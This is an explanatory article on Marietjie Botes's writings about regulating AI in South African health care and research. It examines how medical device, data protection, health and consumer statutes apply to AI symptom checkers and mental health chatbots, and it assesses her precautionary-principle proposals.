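# Marietjie Botes on regulating artificial intelligence in health care and health research in Africa

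## Botes's articles and the South African law they address

Marietjie Botes is a South African lawyer and bioethics scholar who writes on how law should govern artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care and health research. Her subjects include chatbots that offer therapy, software that searches human genomes for signs of disease, and AI tools in telehealth, which is health care delivered remotely by electronic means. South African law covers all of these through four general statutes on health services, personal data, consumer protection and medical devices, the newest of which dates from 2013. In much of her work, Botes examines how well these statutes fit products their drafters did not have in mind. The recommendations in her main articles on AI in health are for South Africa, so applying their conclusions to other African countries requires further argument.

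### Career and writings

Botes spent about 20 years as an attorney working on the law of health technology, financial technology and biotechnology, according to *Dr Marietjie Botes*, an author profile from the legal publisher LexisNexis. She completed a doctorate in biotechnology law at the University of South Africa in 2017, according to the University of Luxembourg's *Dr Marietjie Botes*, and left practice for academia in 2019. Her first academic post was at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in Durban, where she worked on genetic research, the privacy of health information and data sharing. In April 2021 she moved to a university centre in Luxembourg that researches security, reliability and trust. By late 2023 she was coordinating a project on ethical data science at Stellenbosch University, according to *Dr Marietjie Botes*, a participant page from DS-I Africa, an African consortium for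 health data science. Her most recent articles list her address as a neuroscience laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin.

Botes makes most of her argument about AI in health in four texts. In *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty* (2023), a research article in the *South African Journal of Science*, she recommends applying the precautionary principle to the combined use of AI and human genomics. The principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. *Regulatory challenges of digital health*, a brief research report published in *Frontiers in Pharmacology* in April 2025, deals with personal data in mental health apps. She wrote the other two texts with Gabrielle Lobban, business director of the private company Zumbudda. They are an editorial on telehealth in the *South African Medical Journal* (July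 2025) and a longer policy analysis of the same subject in the *South African Journal of Bioethics and Law* (April 2026). In both, they call for a national strategy for AI in health care and a dedicated authority to oversee it.

All four articles analyse law and policy. Botes collected no data from patients or practitioners for them. When she needs evidence of how people behave, such as whether young people in rural KwaZulu-Natal use mental health apps, she uses another team's survey. Her claims about what a statute requires are easier to check because anyone can compare them with the text.

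Her other publications cover a wider range of topics than these four. A computer-science bibliography, *Marietjie Botes*, lists papers from 2022 and 2023 on whether consent still works as a safeguard in digital settings, and one from 2023 on when anonymised health data satisfy the law. She returns to both questions in her work on apps. PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' publications, also lists a paper on a "low-tech" consent procedure that she and her co-authors designed for an indigenous community. More recently, Botes, Labuschaigne and colleagues (2025) examined consent to neurotechnology in South Africa in *Decoding the brain, respecting the person*. In *Before the mind is touched*, Botes and Naidoo ask what the country should learn from Chile, the first state to write protection for brain activity into its constitution, and conclude that South Africa does not necessarily need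 an immediate constitutional amendment. Botes and four co-authors also compare several countries' rules in *The regulation of health data sharing in Africa* (Nienaber McKay, Brand and colleagues, 2024).

### One app under four statutes

When Botes wrote about precaution in 2023, South Africa had no formal policy documents on AI and no AI bill before parliament. Existing law applied to AI only where it happened to fit. The government published a national AI policy framework in 2024, but it only sets out principles and did not change the statutes. Botes concentrates on four of the statutes that bear on AI in health care. Donnelly's *First Do No Harm* (2022) also lists the Health Professions Act, the Hazardous Substances Act and the laws on access to information and electronic transactions.

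An example shows what each of the four covers. Suppose a company offers a symptom checker, an AI phone app that asks a user about a fever and a cough, ranks the likely causes and advises whether to see a doctor. The company keeps the user's answers to improve its software.

Whether this app is a medical device depends on the Medicines and Related Substances Act 101 of 1965 (the Medicines Act), which governs the safety, quality and efficacy of medicines and devices. The Act's definition of a device includes software and depends on the manufacturer's intended use, which can be the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease. *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a notice to industry from the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), confirms that a mobile app can qualify without hardware.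 A program that ranks likely illnesses very probably qualifies, but a mood diary or meditation app probably does not, and Botes points out that many mental health apps fall outside the Act for this reason. The Act could also cover one maker's software but not another's nearly identical product if the two makers describe its purpose differently.

SAHPRA, which regulates medicines and devices, sorts devices into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). The company proposes a class and SAHPRA makes the final decision. Software that directly drives or influences clinical decisions will likely be in class C or D if a mistake could seriously harm a patient, as could happen with an app that tells someone with chest pain to stay at home. For those two classes, the applicant should also show approval from at least one of six foreign jurisdictions that SAHPRA recognises, including the United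 States and the European Union, or prequalification by the World Health Organization. Even then, SAHPRA can ask for more, and it expects a maker who trained a system on foreign data to address whether the system works equally well on South African patients.

On paper, SAHPRA has considerable powers. It can inspect a company after launch, demand corrections, and suspend or revoke an authorisation. But by September 2025 it had still not begun registering individual devices, although the regulations that provide for registration date from December 2016. For now, a company must obtain an establishment licence and list the devices it makes or imports. SAHPRA insists that every AI device needs its authorisation before use in South Africa, but until registration starts, the main formal permission applies to the company, which is a weaker check than a decision on the app itself.

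The user's answers are also subject to the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA), South Africa's general data protection law, whether or not the symptom checker is a medical device. Section 26, in the text that ICT Policy Africa hosts, forbids processing information about a person's health unless the Act authorises it elsewhere, for example when the user consents. Other sections require the company to collect no more than it needs, secure what it holds, and let users see and correct their data. The Act's long title, which LawLibrary's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013) reproduces, also mentions automated decisions and the flow of personal information across borders, which both matter for an AI app that may well run on foreign servers. These requirements do not apply to anonymised data that nobody can trace back to a person, as Brand and colleagues (2023)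 note in *What constitutes adequate legal protection for the collection, use and sharing*, an article on mobile phone data in South African health care.

The Information Regulator enforces POPIA. In March 2026 it published its *Regulations under section 112(2)(c) of the Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2026) in the government gazette, on health information held by certain kinds of organisation. Botes's article on mental health apps appeared almost a year earlier, so her account of POPIA could not include them. The Regulator oversees how data is handled, and has no authority over whether the app mistakes pneumonia for a cold.

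The National Health Act 61 of 2003 governs health services, patient records and health research. Section 14, as reproduced in Acts Online's *National Health Act, 2003* (2003), makes all information about a "user", in effect a patient, confidential. Subject to a separate section on disclosure, nobody may reveal this information without the user's written consent, unless a court order or another law requires it or withholding the information would seriously threaten public health. If the symptom checker sends its summary to a clinic, the clinic must keep that summary confidential like any other patient information. It is less clear whether section 14 binds the company when no clinic or practitioner is involved, because the section protects people who use health services and a stand-alone program may not provide one.

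Stricter rules apply to research. Under section 16, which Acts Online also reproduces, a health care provider who wants to use identifiable records for research needs authorisation from the patient, the head of the establishment and a research ethics committee, which must review health research before it may start. These authorisations are not needed if the research reveals nothing about the patient's identity, as when a hospital runs the symptom checker over old records with no identifying details. Section 71, also in Acts Online's text, is stricter about research or experimentation on a living person, requiring written consent after an explanation of the aims and the possible effects on health. A hospital that tried out the symptom checker on its patients as an experiment would need this consent from each of them.

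The Consumer Protection Act 68 of 2008 sets the duties that suppliers owe to consumers in South Africa, and it treats the user of the symptom checker as a customer. It would be the natural statute to invoke if the company's advertising overstated the app's accuracy. Botes reads the Act as also requiring a business to obtain consent before it collects or discloses personal information, and to be open about how it uses that information. That reading would give the user privacy rights in addition to those under POPIA, and it explains why she directs so many of her proposed amendments at this Act.

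Another set of rules applies to the app only through the doctor who uses it. The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) registers health practitioners and judges their conduct against its ethical guidelines. Late in 2025 the council announced guidance on AI, known as Booklet 20, in HPCSA's *Updated Ethical Guidelines* (2025). Bowmans' *South Africa* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main duties: practitioners must always make the final decision on care, may use only tools validated for reliability and cultural appropriateness, and may not disadvantage a patient who declines AI. A doctor who let the symptom checker's ranking replace a proper assessment could therefore have to answer to the HPCSA, but the company that built the app could not, unless its staff were registered practitioners.

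SAHPRA's notice and the HPCSA's booklet appeared after three of Botes's four core texts. In April 2025 she wrote that the Medicines Act offers no guidance on AI-driven tools. That is correct about the Act, but companies can now consult SAHPRA's notice.

### South Africa and other African countries

South Africa was not unusual in lacking an AI statute. In *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa*, Townsend, Sihlahla and colleagues (2023) searched for one in 12 countries: South Africa, Botswana, Zimbabwe and Malawi in the south; Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda in the east; and Nigeria, Ghana, The Gambia and Cameroon in the west and centre. They gathered 118 documents, including statutes, draft bills, government policies and professional codes, and found no dedicated AI law in any of the 12 countries or at the continental level. They did find laws on data protection,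 digital health, consumer protection and intellectual property that applied to AI indirectly.

Townsend and colleagues chose 12 English-speaking states that had hosted projects of H3Africa, a genomics research programme, and they warn that these do not represent the continent's 54 states. The sample leaves out French-speaking West Africa and all of North Africa. Most of the team worked at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, one of Botes's institutions, so the mapping comes from the same circle of South African health lawyers.

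Of the 12 countries, only South Africa, Kenya and Uganda included software in their legal definition of a medical device, and none mentioned AI or algorithms there. Townsend and colleagues judged the device rules of all three inadequate for AI because they lacked a risk classification suited to AI systems, oversight across a product's whole life, and guidance on how to validate the software and test the data behind it. South Africa was also one of four countries with professional guidelines or policies on telemedicine.

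Since August 2023, SAHPRA's notice has taken up each of those points for South Africa, with the four risk classes, a duty to monitor performance after launch, and clinical validation on independent test data. According to the notice, formal regulatory pathways for AI devices are still to come. Elsewhere in Africa, most of the change has been in AI strategies and data protection. *The Ubuntu Way* (2024), an article on AI in health research, lists Egypt, Mauritius, Senegal, Benin and Rwanda among the countries developing national AI strategies. It reports that at least 36 of the 54 African states had data protection laws, but few had worked out what their rules mean for AI in health research. The African Union's 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data entered into force in June 2023. It has not yet been fully turned into enforceable national rules on health data, according to the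 review *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* (2026).

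## Precaution and ethics review in AI-assisted health research

Botes's 2023 article on precaution examines the use of AI to analyse human genomes. Laboratories have produced so much genomic data since scientists drafted the human genome sequence more than 20 years ago that researchers now rely on machine learning to search it. Botes asks how law should govern this work while much about its effects remains unknown. She prefers the precautionary principle to the risk-based approach, which sorts systems into tiers by estimated risk and imposes heavier duties on the higher tiers.

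### From uncertainty to precaution

Botes first describes the uncertainty in genomics and AI separately. In genomics, researchers may know that a variant is associated with a disease without knowing whether a particular carrier will develop it. In AI, developers may be unable to explain a prediction or say for which patients it will be wrong. She then argues that combining the fields compounds the uncertainty, because AI works fast and at scale and makes it easier to draw sensitive inferences from a genome. She writes that the uncertainties double, but offers no measure of this. One of her own examples suggests the opposite, since software that separates disease-causing variants from harmless ones would reduce researchers' uncertainty if it worked. The combination probably removes some unknowns and adds others.

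Botes's argument depends mostly on the limits of ordinary risk assessment, in which a regulator lists the possible outcomes and estimates how probable each one is. She follows the science policy scholar Andy Stirling, who holds that this method suits only risk in the strict sense, where the probabilities can be known. In his view, it fails under uncertainty, when the outcomes are clear but their probabilities are not; under ambiguity, when people disagree about which outcomes count as harm; and under ignorance, when nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Analysts can still produce a number in these conditions, but it will depend on how they framed the question, so two careful assessments of the same technology may reach different results.

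Botes concludes that precaution should guide regulation. She takes her wording from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which asks only for cost-effective measures. She adds "and technological" after "scientific" in the declaration's phrase "lack of full scientific certainty", which extends an environmental rule to software. South Africa signed the declaration but has seldom applied the principle. She adds that Europe is South Africa's biggest trading partner and that its courts treat precaution as a general principle of law. This is a weak reason to adopt the principle for genomics, and her source for the trade claim is a 2010 McKinsey article.

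### Secondary findings and the charge of incoherence

Her main example is the secondary finding, a medically relevant result unrelated to the purpose of the genomic study that produced it. A diabetes study, for instance, might reveal a variant that raises a participant's risk of breast cancer. It is widely accepted that researchers should report such a result if the condition is imminent and treatable, but there is less support for a duty to search for secondary findings.

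Botes reports an argument by Koplin, Savulescu and Vears that only cost keeps researchers from having a duty to search participants' genomes for results outside the study. At present, searching every genome costs far more than participants are likely to gain. If AI makes the search cheap and treatments keep improving, researchers may become morally obliged to search. Botes says it is uncertain, and may remain so, how far the benefits must exceed the costs before this happens.

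A duty to search would also be hard to carry out. The American College of Medical Genetics has published a list of findings that laboratories should look for and report in clinical sequencing, but the list is not binding. Some researchers follow it strictly, while others hesitate because only a small percentage of disease-linked variants lead to disease. Researchers recontact participants ad hoc, so findings may reach only the people who are easy to find, or only as many as the budget covers.

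Botes presents this as the setting in which precaution applies, but it is difficult to say what precaution recommends, because searching and not searching both risk serious and possibly irreversible harm. A search might save someone from an unsuspected cancer, but it might also lead a healthy person to have surgery because of a variant that would never have caused harm.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this into a general objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he argues that a strong precautionary principle, one that requires regulation whenever there is any possible risk to health, contradicts itself because it forbids both regulating and not regulating, since both carry risks.

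Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that hardly anyone holds it in that form. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. A regulator can also count the harm that a precaution would cause. The Rio wording is weaker still and only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Sunstein calls this version trivial because everyone already complies with it, but the history of asbestos suggests otherwise. Regulators disregarded early warnings for lack of proof, and by the time the link to lung disease was established, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

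The philosopher Daniel Steel makes the weak version more definite by treating it as a rule about which decision methods to use. It excludes methods that need numerical probabilities when nobody has them. This is close to what Botes takes from Stirling, and it is the most defensible reading of her article. It does not settle the secondary findings case, though, because it rules out some ways of deciding without establishing whether researchers should search. Botes also relies on a 2005 UNESCO report, under which people *shall* act against morally unacceptable harm that is plausible but uncertain. That is a stronger demand than Rio's, and she does not choose between the two.

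### The 14 screening criteria

Botes proposes 14 criteria for deciding when precaution applies. If an application triggers none of them, conventional risk assessment is enough. She adapted the list from a 2006 food safety framework by Stirling and others, and one criterion still refers to "concentration thresholds", which suit food contaminants better than software.

Suppose a South African hospital wants to study an AI tool that predicts heart disease from a patient's genome. The developer trained it mostly on data from people of European ancestry, and predictors trained this way tend to be less accurate for people of African ancestry. The table groups the criteria and applies them to this tool.

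| Subject | Criteria | The heart disease predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and rights | Harm to health, life or physical integrity; whether the harm is morally acceptable; effect of disclosing secondary findings on rights; violations of human rights; novel, unforeseeable or adverse impacts | A patient with a falsely low score may go without treatment |
| State of knowledge | Degree and type of uncertainty; reliability, accuracy and bias of predictions; doubts about the data; doubts about the theory or model | The training data include few people like the hospital's patients |
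| Benefit and existing limits | Benefit to individuals or society; clear violation of risk-based thresholds or standards | Some patients may get treatment earlier |
| Power and disagreement | Power asymmetries; differing perceptions of risk; ethical, legal and social concerns, unequal distribution or political mobilisation | The developer controls the model, and patients bear its errors |

The predictor clearly triggers the screen, but it is hard to think of an application that would not. Even a modest program that flags poor-quality DNA readings has some error rate, and Botes's survey of the field finds ethical, legal and social concerns throughout human genomics. Several criteria, such as "benefit to individuals and/or society", are topics to consider, with no obvious threshold for when they are met. Read literally, the screen would send every application to precaution, and conventional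 risk assessment would never be used. Botes probably intends something narrower, since she also writes that only prevalent uncertainty justifies a more precautionary approach, but that would require thresholds, which she does not give. A workable version might use two of the criteria, plausible serious harm and unknown probabilities, to decide whether precaution applies, and the other 12 to decide what to do next.

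The predictor would not clearly meet that condition. Its accuracy in South African patients is unknown, but the hospital could measure it by comparing predictions with later diagnoses, and ordinary risk assessment could use the result. A better example of the uncertainty Stirling has in mind is what future software will be able to infer from the genomes the hospital stores.

The other standard objection is that precaution blocks innovation. Critics argue that technology improves by trial and error and that a precautionary rule would stop the trials. Botes answers that her principle is not a blanket rejection of science and only triggers careful consideration. She does not say which measures should follow once the screen is triggered, and the strength of her answer depends on them. A longer review and a test on local patients would slow innovation only modestly, but a moratorium until the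 science is certain would block the studies in African populations that could correct the predictor's bias.

### Her recommendations and the EU's AI Act

Botes ends with three recommendations for South African legislation. It should regulate technologies in general, including those not yet known, rather than AI alone. It should incorporate the precautionary principle, much as statutes around the world now incorporate consent. It should also cover non-digital technologies that may threaten fundamental rights, such as certain biotechnologies.

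She presents these as lessons from the European Union, which published a draft AI regulation in April 2021. The draft defined AI as software that produces outputs for human-defined objectives using any technique on an annexed list, which included statistical methods. Botes objected that a pocket calculator might qualify as AI and that most software would then face stringent duties. The definition was loose enough to justify her concern about calculators, but her claim about most software went too far because the heavy duties applied only to high-risk systems, as she acknowledges in her conclusion. She also writes that a company can move its system to a lower risk tier by reducing the risks, but the tier depends mainly on what the system is for.

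The EU dropped the list of techniques before it adopted the Act in 2024. The Act now defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate its output, and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A pocket calculator falls outside that definition, so this criticism no longer applies. Her complaint that the draft did not deal with AI in genomics is still relevant, because the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and that exemption covers much of the work she writes about.

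The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the duties would apply more than six years after the draft, which supports Botes's remark that legislation is too slow to protect people from pressing technological harms. The delay also makes her second recommendation, to write precaution into legislation, look odd. Her best answer is that parliament needs to enact a general principle only once, and courts can then develop it case by case.

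Her first recommendation is harder to reconcile with her criticism of the EU. She faults the EU draft for covering too many technologies, but proposes a law that would cover more. Such a law would need a way to identify the dangerous cases, and the 14 criteria are the only one she offers.

The third recommendation was soon tested in South Africa. The country's 2024 guidelines on health research included a section on heritable human genome editing, which changes DNA in ways that pass to a person's descendants. After other scientists criticised the section, Thaldar, Soni, Botes and three co-authors replied with *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines* (2025). The council removed the section a month later, pending further consultation. Heritable editing would trigger several of Botes's criteria, especially the one on novel and unforeseeable impacts. She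 could still defend guidelines on it consistently, because precaution as she defines it can mean allowing research under conditions.

### What ethics committees must ask

South Africa's research ethics committees can already exercise caution case by case. In 2023, Botes said little about these committees beyond noting that plans to recontact participants remain subject to institutional review. The AI Ethics Review Board she proposed in 2025 is for mental health apps.

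The detailed rules are in the National Department of Health's *South African Ethics in Health Research Guidelines* (2024), which took effect in August 2024 and bind all health research with human participants in the country. The section on AI requires review when researchers intend to apply AI in a clinical setting with human participants, but not when they study what a machine can do without involving participants.

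It is less clear whether a study of stored records needs ethics review. The same section warns committees not to treat research on anonymised data as automatically exempt from oversight, because anonymising data is getting harder and new technology may soon identify people even in aggregate data. If a team that trained the heart disease predictor on old genomes without names claimed the exemption, a committee could cite this warning in response. The warning is itself precautionary, since it asks committees to act on a plausible future harm before anyone has proved it.

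When a study does come to review, the committee asks whether the AI meets current standards of accuracy, whether it suits local health care, and whether predictions of future illness could stigmatise people. Researchers must explain how interpretable the model is and should check it regularly for bias. The principal investigator remains responsible for its use, and the committee is expected to re-evaluate the project as new information emerges. According to the guidelines, data drawn mainly from a single group are likely to produce biased results, which is the heart disease predictor's main fault. Committees would catch this without a screen like Botes's, because they ask the same questions about every AI study they review.

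The National Department of Health concedes that ethics committees may need people who understand the technology better to help them with protocols, and that the current approach to review might not suit some stages, such as the deployment of machine learning algorithms. It recommends that committees bring in data science experts, train their members and involve the people whose data a study uses.

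The guidelines' legal standing is also disputed. Thaldar (2025), in *The National Health Research Ethics Council 2024 Guidelines*, calls them "suspended in part, legally precarious in whole". He reports that a colleague appealed to the Minister of Health in mid-2024 against their unqualified endorsement of benefit sharing. In his view, benefit sharing conflicts with the National Health Act's altruistic model, under which participants only recover their costs. The AI section also calls for evidence of benefit sharing, so a successful appeal could affect it. Bellengére and Bellengére, in *Irregular appointment of the NHREC*, challenge the appointment of the council that wrote the guidelines. All three critics work at the University of KwaZulu-Natal's law school, where Botes once worked, and Thaldar regularly co-authors papers with her. The department has kept the guidelines in use and issued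 a revised version in May 2026.

### Sharing data and owning what AI infers

A predictor that works for African patients needs data from many African hospitals, often in several countries. Nienaber McKay and colleagues, including Botes, compared the rules on sharing health data in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. They chose these countries partly for their research output and funding, so the comparison is of little use for understanding countries with few researchers. One example of the obstacles they have in mind is Ghana's data protection law, which requires anyone collecting personal data to get it directly from the person concerned unless an exception such as consent applies. A team that wanted old hospital records would need to qualify for an exception. *Cross-border data sharing for research in Africa* (2025) covers 12 countries, including these five.

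The comparative study differs in emphasis from the article on precaution. It treats legal uncertainty as an unnecessary obstacle to data sharing and argues that governments should repair weak rules, partly to attract research investment. It also notes that neither POPIA nor the EU's data protection regulation defines data sharing, so institutions that collaborate need an agreement that sets out each one's responsibilities.

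Botes helped to draft a template for data transfer agreements, which South African institutions may adopt voluntarily. The 2024 version, SA DTA 1.1, introduced the term "inferential data" for data that come from analysing the shared data and contain new knowledge or hypotheses. For example, one university might send genomes and medical records to another, which cleans them and then uses machine learning to find possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. The first university would still own the original data, since cleaning and reformatting create nothing new. The second would own the markers, unless both had taken part in the analysis, in which case they would own them jointly.

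This rule is clear for many collaborations, but it depends on a distinction between cleaning and analysis that AI blurs. Software often fills gaps in a person's genome by inferring them from similar genomes. That could count as cleaning, which leaves the result with the first university, or as analysis, which gives it to the second. Ownership also does not determine who must act on a secondary finding, since the second university might own the finding while only the first knows how to reach the participant.

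A more basic disagreement is whether anyone can own the data. The 2024 guidelines say that South African law does not allow private ownership of data or human biological material. *Why the South African National Health Research Ethics Council is wrong* disputes this, citing HPCSA guidelines and university policies that support ownership. If the council is right, universities could still make contracts with each other governing access and use, but the template's ownership clauses would have much less legal effect.

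The template divides rights between institutions, whereas *The Ubuntu Way*, by Brenda Odero, David Nderitu and Gabrielle Samuel, starts from the community. It proposes an ethics framework for AI health research based on ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The framework has four principles: communalism and openness, harmony and support, research priorities that empower communities, and community-oriented decision-making. Under the framework, researchers might need a community's approval as well as each participant's consent. They should also begin a project only if the infrastructure exists to distribute the resulting technology fairly.

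That last condition raises the question of whether local clinics could treat the people whom the heart disease predictor flags, which Botes's 14 criteria do not cover. The framework also considers environmental damage from data centres and discarded hardware, which she mentions only briefly. Odero and her co-authors admit that its weak point is the word "community", which could mean a village, a nation or something larger. They add that ubuntu has historically been a local idea under which outsiders were sometimes treated as less than full persons, and they take seriously the feminist concern that it can entrench patriarchy. Researchers who pooled genomes from five countries would have to decide whose approval counted before they could apply the framework.

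## Consent and data protection in AI mental health apps

Botes's 2025 article examines how much South African law protects people who use AI mental health apps. Someone who downloads a therapy chatbot usually has only a consent screen, whereas an ethics committee reviews a health research study before anyone takes part. Botes considers POPIA, the National Health Act and the Consumer Protection Act a solid foundation, but her central claim is that these general statutes do not fit apps that use AI to hold conversations, assess moods and recommend therapy. For example, none of them sets out how a company should validate its software's conclusions about a user's mental health or what security a depression questionnaire needs.

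Botes alleges gaps in all four statutes, including the Medicines Act. Some are real, but others look smaller once one reads the relevant sections. She also misses two gaps that affect many of the people she wants to protect.

### Evidence on users and misuse

Her main evidence on South African users is a 2023 study by Mindu and colleagues, who studied young people in Ingwavuma, a rural area of KwaZulu-Natal. Botes reports that 91% of participants had access to a smartphone and 87% to the internet, but only 22% had received any mental health education. About half had heard of mental health apps, and none had used one. Participants complained about the cost of mobile data, worried about privacy and wanted simpler apps in their own languages. Some had religious or cultural objections.

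These answers support her proposals for plain language and translation. They are not evidence that apps mistreat rural users, because nobody in the study had used one. They also fit poorly with her statement that such apps have gained significant traction in South Africa. Students in the cities may well use them more, but she gives no figures.

Botes relies mostly on foreign cases of data misuse. She reports that the therapy services BetterHelp and Talkspace shared users' conversations and assessments with advertisers without clear consent, although her source is a book chapter on social media in counselling. Machinya (2026), in *The Pacing Problem in mHealth Regulation*, adds the example of the period-tracking app Flo, which faced several lawsuits over unauthorised sharing of sensitive data.

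Botes's South African example doesn't support her argument about third-party data sharing. She blames weak rules on such sharing for a data breach at the National Health Laboratory Service, which runs diagnostic tests for the country's public hospitals and clinics, but the breach was a ransomware attack in 2024. A criminal group called BlackSuit reportedly stole about 1.2 terabytes of data and erased backups, and doctors had to go back to paper records. The hackers broke in, so a duty to disclose data-sharing partners would not have stopped them. The attack is good evidence for stricter security, but very weak evidence about apps that pass data to advertisers.

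### One user under POPIA

Nomsa is an imaginary 20-year-old student in Durban who speaks isiZulu at home. She downloads a therapy chatbot from a South African company, enters her email address, fills in a mood questionnaire and taps "I agree" under several pages of terms in English. The company keeps its data on a foreign server, pays a firm to analyse it and shares some of it with an advertiser.

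Botes writes that section 11 of POPIA requires the company to obtain Nomsa's explicit consent before it collects sensitive health data. But consent is only one of six grounds in that section, according to the text on LawLibrary. A company may also process personal information if it needs to do so to perform a contract with the user or to pursue its own legitimate interests. For example, it could store Nomsa's email address on the contract ground without asking for her consent. Machinya makes the same mistake about section 11.

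Other sections of the Act give Nomsa's mood questionnaire more protection. Section 26 bans processing health information, with exceptions in sections 27 to 33, and a company that relies on an exception must still meet the Act's ordinary conditions. Section 27 allows processing with consent. Section 32 has separate authorisations for health information. One covers medical professionals and health care institutions that treat the person, but a software company with no clinicians would struggle to use it. In practice, the chatbot company probably does need Nomsa's consent, so Botes's conclusion is roughly right, although it relies on the wrong section. The law's requirements are less clear for data that only suggests illness, such as the hours Nomsa spends on exercises for panic attacks.

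POPIA defines consent as a "voluntary, specific and informed expression of will". Consent is hard to call specific when a user taps once to accept pages of English terms that cover storage, analysis and advertising together. The statute sets a higher standard than the industry follows, and the problem is enforcement.

Botes also says that POPIA does not sufficiently regulate sharing with cloud providers and analytics companies. The Act does partly cover this sharing. It calls a firm that processes data on another's behalf an "operator", and LawLibrary lists sections 20 and 21 as covering operators and their security measures. The advertiser uses the data for its own purposes, so it needs its own legal ground. Nomsa has no way of finding out who has her data, because section 18, which covers what a company must tell users when it collects information, does not require the company to name every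 recipient.

POPIA does provide specific mechanisms for complying with its rules on transfers abroad, contrary to what Botes says. Section 72, also on LawLibrary, lets a company send data to a foreign recipient that is subject to an adequate law, binding corporate rules or a binding agreement. The company can therefore use a server in a country with weak privacy law if its contract with the host is strong enough. Under section 57, the company also needs the Information Regulator's prior authorisation to send health data to a country without adequate protection.

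A more serious problem, which she does not discuss, is that section 72 applies to a responsible party in South Africa that sends data abroad. If Nomsa had chosen a foreign company's app, she would have given that company her data directly. POPIA covers a foreign company only if it uses means in South Africa to do more with information than forward it. The Act does not settle whether a user's own phone counts as such means. Several of the apps Botes names, including Headspace and Calm, belong to foreign companies.

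Her complaint about automated decisions is much stronger, although she does not mention section 71, which deals with them. This section protects people from decisions that have legal consequences or affect them substantially, if the decision rests solely on automated processing intended to profile them. Davis and Trott (2024), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*, find its wording unclear because it does not explain what counts as a profile, or whether a decision is still solely automated if an employee approves it afterwards. The Information Regulator had issued no guidance on the section when they wrote. The company also does not have to tell anyone that it has made such a decision, which makes the right difficult to use.

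Most of what a therapy chatbot does would fall outside section 71. A suggestion that Nomsa try a breathing exercise has no legal consequences, and it may be hard to show that it affects her substantially, even if it is bad advice for someone in crisis. The section might help if an insurer's software refused her cover because of a score the chatbot had given her. Davis and Trott also point out that POPIA does not mention inferred information. The software can infer from Nomsa's answers that she is depressed, even if she never types it. The Act's definition of personal information is broad enough that it probably covers this inference, but she can hardly correct it if she does not know about it.

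Botes alleges several smaller gaps in POPIA, which the table checks against the Act.

| Alleged gap | What POPIA provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The Act does not set mental health data apart from other health data | The definition of personal information names mental health, and section 26 covers health data of every kind | Partial: there is no separate category, but the stricter rules already apply |
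| It does not specify how app companies should handle breaches | Section 22 gives people a right to know when an unauthorised person has obtained their data | Overstated |
| It has no detailed security standards for digital platforms | Section 19 imposes a general duty to secure data | Real, though general wording can also cover new technology |
| It gives little guidance on anonymising data | De-identified data must resist any "reasonably foreseeable method" of identifying the person | Partial: the Act does not say whose methods count |
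| It does not clarify when a company may refuse to delete data | Section 24 covers deletion and section 14 covers how long a company may keep records | Partial: neither section deals specifically with records of ongoing therapy |

If Nomsa were 16, she would be a child under POPIA, which prohibits processing children's information unless an exception applies. The obvious exception is consent from a parent or guardian, so a teenager who wanted help without telling her parents would probably have to lie about her age or go without. Botes lists school-aged students among the typical users of these apps but doesn't mention this rule. She does raise a related problem with adults whose mental condition prevents them from understanding what they agree to. The Act leaves this gap because it lets someone else consent only for children.

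### Health and consumer law

Botes reads the confidentiality rules in the National Health Act as binding health care providers who work through apps. That reading fits a platform where a registered psychologist talks to patients by video. Nomsa's chatbot involves no practitioner, so, like the stand-alone symptom checker, it may fall outside the Act. This is a bigger gap than the lack of guidance on cloud storage and AI, which Botes emphasises.

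Her account of the Consumer Protection Act has more serious errors. She cites section 69 as requiring businesses to obtain consent before they collect or disclose personal information, but that section is about how consumers enforce their rights. Section 69 of POPIA deals with electronic direct marketing and does involve consent, so she may have confused the two. The Consumer Protection Act's own privacy provisions are narrow. According to Labour Guide's *Consumer’s right to privacy*, section 11 lets people refuse or block unwanted direct marketing.

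She also cites sections 22 to 24 as imposing a duty to keep personal information accurate and use it fairly. Section 22 is about plain language. Sections 23 and 24 are about the disclosure of prices and the labelling of products, according to a copy of the Act in *Annexure 19* (2022). Section 41, her last citation, is more relevant. As reproduced in acts.co.za's *Consumer Protection Act, 2008* (2008), it forbids suppliers to mislead consumers in their marketing, including by leaving out a material fact if the omission amounts to deception. A company that advertised its chatbot as completely private while selling data to advertisers would very likely breach section 41, but one that made no promises about privacy might not.

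The gap in this statute is therefore wider than Botes thinks, which is a problem for her reforms because most of them would amend it. She presents them as improvements to existing consent rules, but parliament would in effect have to write a data protection chapter into consumer law. That would be legally possible, since under section 3 of POPIA, conditions in another statute prevail if they are more extensive. But companies would then have two sets of privacy rules, enforced by two bodies, and Botes herself wants the statutes harmonised. Nearly everything she proposes would fit more naturally in POPIA.

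### The intended use test

Unlike the privacy statutes, the Medicines Act could require evidence that a chatbot works. As with the symptom checker, whether the Act applies depends on intended use. The 2016 device regulations, which Machinya quotes, define this as the purpose the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions and in promotional materials. Nomsa's chatbot is a medical device if the company advertises it as a treatment for depression, but if the company advertises it as a friendly companion for stressful days, it is probably a wellness product and can be sold without clinical validation. Botes points to this gap. One review that Machinya cites examined 82 apps for people with bipolar disorder and found none with a robust clinical basis.

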